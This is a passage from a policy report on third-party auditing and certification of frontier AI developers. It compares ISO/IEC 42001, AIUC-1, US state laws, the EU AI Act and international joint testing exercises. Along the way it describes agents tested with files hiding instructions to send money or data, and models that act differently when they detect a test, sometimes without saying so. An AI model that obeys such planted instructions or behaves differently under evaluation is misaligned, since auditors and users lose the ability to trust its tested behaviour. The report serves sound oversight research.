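The document doesn't identify any model or version. It contains no test results, so a reader can't learn how often the agents make mistakes, whether an attacker could take them over, or what harm the underlying models could do if misused. The audit also doesn't cover the companies that trained the outside models. Automation Anywhere could change every model it uses before 2028 and the document's wording would still be accurate. The certificate is useful to a customer who wants to know that someone at the company is responsible for AI risks and that an outsider has checked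 the paperwork, but it would be of almost no use to a regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough to allow into the country.

### Do certified companies perform better?

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to know whether it reduces harm. Older standards with the same design provide some moderately encouraging evidence.

David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), matching those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, though their total injury costs did not. Matching can't rule out that better-run companies were more likely to choose certification.

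A study of workplace safety is closer to what an AI regulator would want to know. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Toffel studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO's current standard on health and safety at work. These workplaces tended to be safer than others even before they were certified. After certification, their injury and illness cases fell by about a fifth relative to comparable workplaces. So certification seems to have both identified workplaces that were already careful and encouraged them to improve.

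We should not expect the same result for frontier AI. The management-system approach depends on feedback. Employers count injuries, so a manager who sees the number rise can look for the cause and try something else. AI developers get similar feedback on common problems such as biased answers or leaks of customer data, and ISO/IEC 42001 may well help with those. They get hardly any on the rare and severe failures that worry governments most. A company can also have a good management system and still make a bad product, as did the breast implant maker PIP, whose quality system passed one audit after another.

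### AIUC-1, a certificate that includes tests

AIUC-1, a newer private standard, is meant to supply the missing tests. It covers AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* lists Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, among them.

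According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the applicant first finds out where it falls short and fixes the gaps with help from AIUC's team. AIUC then attacks the applicant's AI agent to see whether it invents facts, leaks data, misuses its tools, produces harmful output or obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. An outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. AIUC repeats the technical tests and revises the standard every quarter.

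| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A company's management of AI | A particular AI agent |
| Technical tests | Samples of the company's controls | Simulated attacks on the agent |
| Follow-up | A visit at least once a year | New tests every quarter |
| Who approves the auditors | National accreditors | AIUC itself |

The AIUC-1 tests are more informative than a management-system audit for a customer about to give an agent access to its email and files. But AIUC owns the standard, approves the auditors, helps applicants prepare and runs the tests. ISO's rules would not let a certifier advise its clients in this way. They also list ownership among the threats to impartiality, so AIUC would at least have to explain having an investor from a leading AI developer. AIUC also works in insurance, which gives it a financial reason to want accurate tests, at least for the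 kinds of loss that customers can claim for.

Established certifiers are taking an interest in the scheme, and the British company BSI offers it alongside its older services (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). The applicant still chooses its auditor and which agent to submit, and the standard has no definition of an agent to limit the second choice. A company could submit a cautious customer-service bot and leave out the coding agent that can change its live systems.

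## Which laws and pledges now call for outside AI auditors?

Companies get ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates to please customers, not to comply with a law. Illinois will make the largest frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models calls for outside evaluators. Six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. No public authority approves the auditor in any of these three cases.

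### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, a frontier AI law with an audit requirement, in July 2026. California's and New York's frontier AI laws have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement starts a year later.

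Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that first meets both tests after the duty begins has 90 days before the duty applies to it.

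The auditor checks whether the developer complies with one section of the Act. Under that section, the developer has to:

- publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks;
- publish a report with each new or substantially changed model, including a summary of its risk assessments;
- send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months;
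- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

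The developer chooses its own danger thresholds, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001. But the framework is public, so outsiders can at least see and criticise the thresholds, and a developer that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the law.

#### The auditor and the report

Illinois has no procedure for approving auditors. The Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't expressly stop the auditor from also selling advice to the developer, whereas ISO/IEC 42006 does stop certifiers from doing this.

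The developer must give the auditor all the "materials" the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The Act doesn't mention access to the model, so a developer might argue that its test records are enough.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit's methods. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general.

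It is less clear how much of the report the state itself can see. One clause lets officials request the report "with redactions". Another exempts unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to get some. Either way, a foreign regulator could read the public version, which is more than it would normally get from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

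A bad audit report doesn't stop the developer from releasing a model. The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so bad publicity will probably worry developers more.

The first audits may not be very informative, because the duty to have a framework starts on the same day as the duty to audit it. But California already requires the large developers to publish similar frameworks, so they will have something to build on.

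#### Audits done elsewhere

The Act does not require the auditor to be American, so a competent Norwegian firm could do the work. But the developer could impose restrictions on the firm to protect US national security.

The Act recognizes equivalent rules only if they are federal. If the agency finds that a federal law, regulation or guidance document requires equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports, a developer can declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. Breaking the federal rule then counts as breaking the Illinois one. The Act offers no such option to a developer that has passed an equivalent audit under European or Japanese law.

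### California regulates the auditors first

California has made rules for AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. Its governor signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026.

The first, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. The law isn't limited to frontier models. An audit is covered if it examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, which presumably means California law, since auditors must list the California laws they work under. If so, an audit done only to comply with Illinois law wouldn't be covered.

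To register, an auditor submits its contact details, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, and an operating procedure that includes the auditor's standards and its reasons for thinking its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a registration number and a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. The agency doesn't have to test auditors' competence before registering them, but it can later investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register.

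In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified on the California bills, calls the arrangement a licensing process. The term fits in that auditors can't work unless they are registered, but it may lead readers to assume wrongly that California will examine auditors before registering them.

The rules on independence are more detailed than in Illinois. An auditor can't evaluate its own work or assign anyone who, as the client's employee, had a significant role in the audited matter during the past 12 months. Nobody can negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the client for a year afterwards, but the final law does not. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the independence rules, which should suit the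 big accounting firms.

The report goes to the client, who doesn't have to publish it or give it to the state. The report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. This rule is useful because readers of an AI audit need to know what the developer refused to show.

#### Designated verifiers

The second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is closer to accreditation. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. Designated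 verifiers will report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods and funding.

No developer has to use a designated verifier, though the original bill offered a strong reason to do so. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a designated body had certified the model that caused the harm. In the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This gives developers less reason to look for a lenient verifier, but also less reason to hire any verifier.

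SB 813 may leave some room for foreign audits. The agency must consider international auditing standards and, where practicable, allow the use of audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements" if those audits also meet California's requirements. The clause doesn't limit the similar requirements to American ones, but much will depend on how the agency applies it.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that California's laws prepare the ground for future audit requirements. Given the dates in the laws, 2028 and 2029 look more likely.

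Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), became law in April 2026 and took effect on 1 July. It required a legislative commission to study whether the state should have a framework for independent verifiers of AI and, if so, whether to license them. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026. The law doesn't require anyone to be audited or licensed, and legislators would need to pass another law to impose either requirement.

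### The White House accord

President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as Trump ordered federal agencies to do the same day.

The two-page accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

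1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

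The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for auditors to finish an audit.

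A company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor will presumably check. The auditor could use that month to point out gaps in the drafts. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later be judging its own work.

The accord also doesn't specify who counts as independent or qualified, whether the auditor may test models or only read documents, or what it means for a control to be "working". The last is hard to define even in good faith, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes how difficult it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A company could arguably meet the December deadline by giving a new contract to the firm that already audits its ISO/IEC 42001 system, even if that firm cannot test a model for dangerous capabilities.

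The board committee is the only named recipient of the auditor's report, so governments and the public might learn that a company has an auditor but not what the auditor found.

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord does say that governments may eventually want to turn these measures into law. Existing law may also have a small effect, because US consumer protection rules forbid deceptive claims, and a company that advertised an independent audit it never had would risk violating them.

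Congress has not passed a law requiring outside audits of frontier developers. The VET AI Act, a bill in the current Congress, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would send the most powerful models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, and they would not choose or pay their own examiner.

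### The EU's notified bodies and outside evaluators

The EU AI Act gives outside assessors, called notified bodies, a role in checking only two groups of "high-risk" systems.

The first group is AI that forms part of a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device or a lift. If the product's own law requires a notified body, that body also checks the AI against the Act. The second group is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their makers can assess the systems themselves if they fully apply the EU's official technical standards, but otherwise need a notified body. For certain public users, including the police, a government authority acts as the notified body.

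Makers of the other high-risk systems on the Act's list, including software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, assess themselves.

A notified body examines the maker's quality management system and technical documents against the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. It can ask for the training data and run its own tests. If that isn't enough, it can demand access to the trained model. Its certificate lasts up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for the listed uses, although a substantial modification can require a new assessment sooner. Usually only the maker and the notified body see the report, but authorities can ask for the documents.

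Each member state designates its own notified bodies, and the Commission and other states can object within a short period. The high-risk rules were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The delay also gives auditors more time to qualify, which is probably welcome after the problems with medical devices.

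#### Article 39

A notified body must normally be a legal entity in an EU member state. As an exception, Article 39 lets assessors in countries that have an agreement with the EU do a notified body's work if they meet the same requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

The EU's older recognition agreements cover only listed product types, so the EU and the other country would have to add AI to the list. Switzerland's experience with medical devices suggests that this could take years and depend on unrelated disputes. A foreign certifier may find it quicker to open a subsidiary in the EU, as Britain's BSI did for medical devices when the United Kingdom left.

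#### The code of practice

No notified body certifies the general-purpose models that frontier developers make. The Act gives developers of models with "systemic risk" extra duties to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, has systemic risk. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

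The safety chapter calls for independent outside evaluators as well as the developer's own tests. A developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The second exception accounts for the shortage of evaluators, but a developer could exploit it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

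The code calls for evaluators to have suitable expertise and protect confidential information, but they don't need a licence or accreditation. Developers send the available outside reports to the Commission's AI Office, which can judge whether the work was good enough. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

Article 39 doesn't apply to these evaluators because they aren't acting as notified bodies. An American or British organisation can therefore test a model for the code without any agreement between governments. The EU is already fairly open to foreign evaluators of frontier models, although each developer chooses its own.

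### Britain and Asia

Britain considered accrediting AI auditors and decided it was too early. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, favours a professional certification or registration scheme for individual auditors in the longer term, but does not oblige developers to hire an auditor. The government planned to start with an £11 million innovation fund, work on the skills auditors need and the information developers should give them, and a group of interested organisations that would write a voluntary code of ethics.

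China requires more testing than most countries but does not require an outside assessor. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file it with the authorities. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, the company can do the assessment itself or hire a third party. For example, it must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the service's answers must be acceptable. Illinois sets no such numerical pass mark. However, much of the Chinese test concerns politically or socially unacceptable content, so a foreign regulator would learn little from a pass about risks from weapons or loss of control.

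South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, encourages companies to get "high-impact" AI verified or certified before offering it, but doesn't make this a condition of sale. Developers of very large models must assess and reduce the models' risks and report the results to the government, but the Act doesn't require an outside audit.

Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate problems and give advice, but it sets no penalties and creates no system of audits. Singapore also relies on voluntary testing. Its AI Verify programme publishes testing tools, and a 2025 pilot matched specialist testers with companies that use AI. The pilot mostly examined particular applications, such as a hospital's summarising tool. A country without frontier developers may gain more from this kind of testing than from trying to audit a model made abroad.

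### The requirements compared

This table leaves out Britain and the four Asian countries, where developers can comply with the rules described above without hiring an outside auditor.

| Instrument and date | Who is audited, and against what | Who approves the auditor | Who sees the report | Foreign auditors and audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers, against the Act and their own frameworks | Nobody | The public and the state, with redactions | No bar on foreign auditors; only federal rules can replace the Illinois audit |
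| California AB 1405, from 1 January 2029 | No new duty to be audited; covers audits of compliance with state law | State agency registers auditors without testing competence | The client | Foreign auditors must register; no rule on foreign audits |
| California SB 813, criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No duty to be audited | State agency designates verifiers who apply | No duty to share audit reports; the state sees verifiers' methods | May allow audits made for similar requirements |
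| Virginia HB 797, study due 1 November 2026 | Nobody | Nobody yet; licensing was a question for the study | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Some biometric systems and AI in regulated products, against the Act | Member state, subject to objections | The maker; authorities on request | Only under an agreement with the EU (Article 39) |
| EU code of practice, published July 2025 | Signatories' models with systemic risk, through outside evaluation | Nobody | The developer and the AI Office | Foreign evaluators can take part |
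| White House accord, auditor due by 31 December 2026 | Six signatories, against their own controls | Nobody | A committee of the company's board | Not addressed |

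## What could a certificate for an AI developer truthfully say?

A certificate for an AI developer could cover a model, a product built on that model, or the company itself. Each needs different evidence. With today's methods, an auditor can honestly report what it examined at a company, over what period, and what it found, but not that the company's AI is safe.

### A model, a product or a company

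| | Model | Deployed system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Tests of one fixed version, with safeguards on and off | Attacks on the product as customers use it, including its filters and tools | Decision records, interviews, security checks, records of computing use, and some repeated tests |
| What it would miss | Tools and safeguards added later, and every other model | Models used only inside the company, and theft of the weights | What a particular model can do, unless the auditor also tests it |
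| Closest equivalent | Approval of an aircraft engine | Type certificate for a whole aircraft, or a notified body's certificate for a device | Factory inspection for medicines, or an MDSAP audit for devices |

Regulators approve a new aircraft engine and then separately approve the aircraft that carries it. The engines of the Boeing 737 MAX were not faulty, and Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, treat the plane's two crashes as failures to fit parts together safely. They explain that aerospace auditors test for a fault at the level where it would occur, so checking for faults in how the parts work together requires testing the whole system.

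AI testing, by comparison, focuses far more on the model than on the full system. Davis et al. cite an earlier count in which 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI were aimed at the model and only 3 per cent at the full system. Their review found 58 documents on auditing AI beyond the model, but nearly two-thirds proposed or discussed an approach without applying an existing one. They searched in late 2024, so the review doesn't include newer work on AI agents.

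A customer would learn more from a certificate for a deployed system than from one for a model, because safeguards can make a capable model fairly safe and tools can make a seemingly harmless one dangerous. A system certificate would still not cover the models a developer uses only internally. Illinois considers those models risky enough to require regular reports on them.

A certificate for an AI developer would resemble a factory inspection. After a drug factory inspection, though, a regulator still decides whether to approve the drug. Most countries have no regulator that makes this decision about AI models, so people would probably expect a developer's certificate to settle more than a factory inspection does.

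### The case for auditing the whole company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should treat the company as the main thing to assess, even when a particular audit concentrates on one part of it. Otherwise an auditor can be right about the part and wrong about the company. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways to make one:

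- The auditor examines the best-behaved product. Larkspur, the invented developer, might have a cautious public chatbot and a much less restricted model that only its own engineers use.
- The product changes after the audit. Larkspur might keep the same model but loosen a filter or let it use a new tool.
- Safe parts combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out as a series of small steps when it controls other software.
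- The auditor checks the wrong security boundary. Larkspur could protect its public service well and its stored weights badly, and a thief who copied the weights would leave all the filters behind.

To avoid these errors, the paper recommends that auditors examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Records of hardware use can reveal an undisclosed training run. Knowing who makes decisions, and under what pressure, helps an auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents.

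The first and last errors are the best argument for this approach, because testing one product would never uncover a second model or a badly guarded server. But auditing a whole company requires standards to audit it against. The paper acknowledges that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards, and that researchers still have to work out how to combine the evidence into one picture of a company's risk. In the meantime, auditors would mostly compare each company with its own policies. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test or audit AI and could gain from broader audits. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but I think it holds up.

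### Four levels of assurance

Auditors can put very different amounts of effort into examining a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a finding deserves. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access | Deception it could rule out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | One system through a software interface, in several versions and with filters on or off; some internal documents | None; the auditor largely takes the company's word | $300,000–600,000 |
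| AAL-2 | Several months or more | A partial view inside key systems; logs, internal safety arguments, incident records; staff from several departments | Favourable test results picked from a larger set, but not planned concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Everything, including weights, training data and any relevant employee | Most concealment, including large secret training runs, but not tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
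| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise visits and several independent teams | Deliberate deception by a well-funded company, unless it uses a wholly new method | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The audits that Illinois will require don't fully match either level, because they give auditors broad access to documents, as at AAL-2, but no clear right to test the model, which even AAL-1 requires.

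Brundage and colleagues judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for three connected reasons. The first is that the auditor would have to show that nothing important is missing. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or disable a safety feature with a small edit. Rewards for whistleblowers would help. So would a full account of how the company used its computing power, but reliable methods for producing one are still in development.

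Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information that would convince a sceptical outsider is often what the company, or its government, most wants to protect. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets two parties run a test while each keeps its own material private, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

The auditor would also have to keep monitoring the system, because a company can change it almost instantly. Zero-knowledge proofs, a type of cryptographic method, could let a company prove a fact about its system without revealing anything else, but they need too much computing power to be practical at this scale. The paper suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

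For now, any truthful certificate has to rest on the assumption that the company isn't actively deceiving its auditor. That is a lot for a foreign regulator to assume, and the assumption was wrong in the case of PIP, a French breast implant maker that deceived its auditor.

### How far do laboratories agree?

Even when a company is honest, the auditor needs tests that another competent laboratory could repeat. The best evidence on repeatability comes from a ten-member international network of government AI institutes, which has published three joint exercises.

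In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used school maths problems and a reading test that includes questions with no answer. Both tests were old and easy for the model, which makes the disagreement more surprising.

| Institute | Maths, % correct | Reading, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
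| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The institutes' results differed by up to 6.5 points in maths and 9.4 in reading. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the maths gap came from differences in how the institutes extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much they let it write. The institutes found this by sharing code and reading the transcripts together, and the corrected scores were within two points of one another.

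The reading gap arose instead because the American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving its instructions, while the other two teams kept theirs basic. None of them had made a mistake. The British and American teams gave margins of error below one point, but these evidently did not include the effect of such choices. A certificate reporting "82.7, plus or minus 0.3" would therefore overstate the precision of the result.

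The second exercise, in February 2025, examined testing in different languages. Singapore ran the main tests on its own platform, so the exercise revealed little about differences between laboratories.

The third covered AI agents, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. One part tested whether two agents would commit fraud or leak private information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something criminal. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or data to a stranger.

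The larger model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 per cent. These scores reflect more than safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or, in some tasks, by using its tools badly. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once. They also used two other AI models as judges, which disagreed with human graders on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. The human graders sometimes disagreed with one another too, for instance on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

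In the other part, the British, Australian and EU institutes had two models attempt 119 hacking exercises, ten times each. On the easier set of 79, one model had mixed results on 57 per cent of the exercises, solving them on some attempts but not on others. The other model had mixed results on 49 per cent. An auditor who tried each exercise once could easily get a different result the next day.

Raising the randomness setting made one of the two models perform worse. The full report identifies it as Model E, but the official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, names Model F. This is probably a labelling error, but a similar error in a certificate could credit one developer with another's result.

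The joint exercises were meant to improve methods, and nobody proposed using them to certify a model. But they suggest that a certificate should describe the test settings as carefully as the score, and that a foreign laboratory should repeat some of the testing before a regulator relies on the certificate.

### How other laboratories prove their competence

Laboratories that test drinking water or blood take part in similar comparisons, called proficiency tests. An organiser sends each laboratory an identical sample without revealing the answer, then scores the results:

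z = (laboratory's result − accepted result) ÷ allowed spread

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires accredited laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist. A score between −2 and 2 in such a comparison is satisfactory, while a laboratory that scores below −3 or above 3 has to find out what went wrong. Accreditors use the scores as evidence of competence.

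If an organiser had accepted 96 as the right maths score in the first joint exercise and allowed a spread of 2, Singapore's original 89.9 would have scored about −3, and the laboratory would have had to look for the error that the institutes later found. The reading test would be harder to score, because the right result depends on how hard each laboratory is supposed to try to raise the model's score. The organiser would have to set the instructions in advance or tell every laboratory to aim for the highest score it could get.

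A proficiency test for AI auditors also needs a sample that stays the same. A model with public weights would work if every laboratory ran it the same way. An organiser could train a model to have a hidden ability and see which laboratories found it. This would test the skill that matters most in an auditor of frontier models, without anyone needing access to a company's secrets.

Not every institute in the network has shown that it can run a test. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published records of the network's three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, and Canada translated and analysed results, but neither has a documented role in running a model. The records don't show whether they chose this. Either way, the exercises give other regulators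 no evidence that either institute could repeat a developer's tests.

Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network, although Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) have since run one together on agents that leak data during ordinary use. The network, which renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025, has also published guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises them to define what they want to measure, keep the questions used for tuning separate from those used for the final score, and record every setting. It also warns that a company hosting a model may run it in a degraded form, so that the evaluator tests a weaker version than the developer did.

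The guidance is sound for question-and-answer tests, but it leaves out agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things. A certificate for a frontier developer would depend heavily on all three.

### Models that notice the test

Testing also relies on a model behaving the same way in a test as in ordinary use. In the third joint exercise, some agents remarked that their surroundings were simulated. One created a fake identity as asked, then advised using "such simulations responsibly". The network's guidance now warns that a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, and may recognise a test without mentioning it.

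Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a related effect that the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported in August 2026. Transluce's researchers kept the tasks the same but changed who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did.

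Some tests would still be useful despite small average effects. If a model solves a hacking exercise, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it identifies the exercise as a test. Failures and refusals are harder to interpret because the model might act differently elsewhere, and unfortunately these are the results a safety certificate would mostly report.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that reading random conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. Samples of real use can show that a model behaves differently with customers than it did in tests, but they come too late to inform the decision to release it.

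### What records, staff and incidents can add

Besides using tests, auditors at AAL-2 would read decision records, study past incidents and interview staff from several departments. This evidence stays the same even if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and incident reports describe what happened in real use.

Records can also expose a lie, as PIP's purchasing records probably would have done if its auditor had read them. Records of computing use could likewise show that an AI company had done more training than its declared models account for, but the auditor would have to ask for them and have time to check them.

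Chiodo puts more weight on talking to staff than on reading documents. He says an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and needs staff who can explain them. An engineer might mention in five minutes that the team ran the final safety test after the launch date had been announced. But interviews depend on employees feeling free to talk, and employees can't report a danger that nobody at the company has noticed.

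This evidence is therefore much better at showing how a company behaved than what its next model can do. If Larkspur's own tests missed a dangerous ability, its records will contain the same mistake, and there will be no incidents to study until somebody uses that ability.

### Two sentences for one developer

Suppose that Penhale, the invented auditor, has spent four months at Larkspur and now has to write its finding. It could defend this sentence:

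> Penhale assessed Larkspur at AAL-2 from March to June 2027. It found that, before releasing its model Heron 4, Larkspur ran the cyberattack tests required by its published release procedure, and that the responsible officer saw the results before approving the release. Penhale repeated 50 of the 200 tests six times each, with safeguards off, and saw no successful attack. It did not examine Larkspur's other models or rule out deliberate concealment.

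The sentence is awkward, but another auditor with the same access could check every part of it. It also keeps Larkspur's conduct separate from Heron's abilities. A foreign regulator would know which model and procedure to ask about, and could decide for itself whether the procedure was strict enough. The full certificate would also need to state which changes would invalidate it.

The repeated tests are weaker evidence than they sound. When *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For Penhale's 300 attempts, that is 1 per cent. An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The true risk could be higher, because six attempts at the same test aren't fully independent and real attackers may be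 more skilful than Penhale.

Larkspur's marketing department might prefer this:

> Penhale certifies that Larkspur is a safe developer whose AI cannot help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

Penhale could not defend that sentence. "Whose AI" includes models that Penhale never saw. "Cannot" means that no attempt will ever succeed, which 300 failed attempts don't prove. "Safe" is undefined and would cover risks that Penhale didn't examine, such as help with biological weapons. Without a date or a version, the sentence would also appear to apply to every model Larkspur releases later.

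A badge reading "AAL-2 certified" would be misleading. The levels measure how thoroughly the auditor examined the company, but buyers would naturally take a higher number to mean a safer company. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

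## How can AI auditors be kept competent and independent?

In most current schemes, AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, as medical device makers and holders of ISO certificates do. Auditors who want repeat business therefore have an incentive to report favorably. Governments can weaken that incentive by supervising auditors, having someone other than the developer choose and pay them, or testing models themselves. A field experiment in India found that auditors became far more honest when the companies they audited no longer chose or paid them. That result may not carry over to frontier AI, because the experiment involved hundreds of factories and only a handful of companies build frontier models.

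### Why choosing your own auditor is a problem

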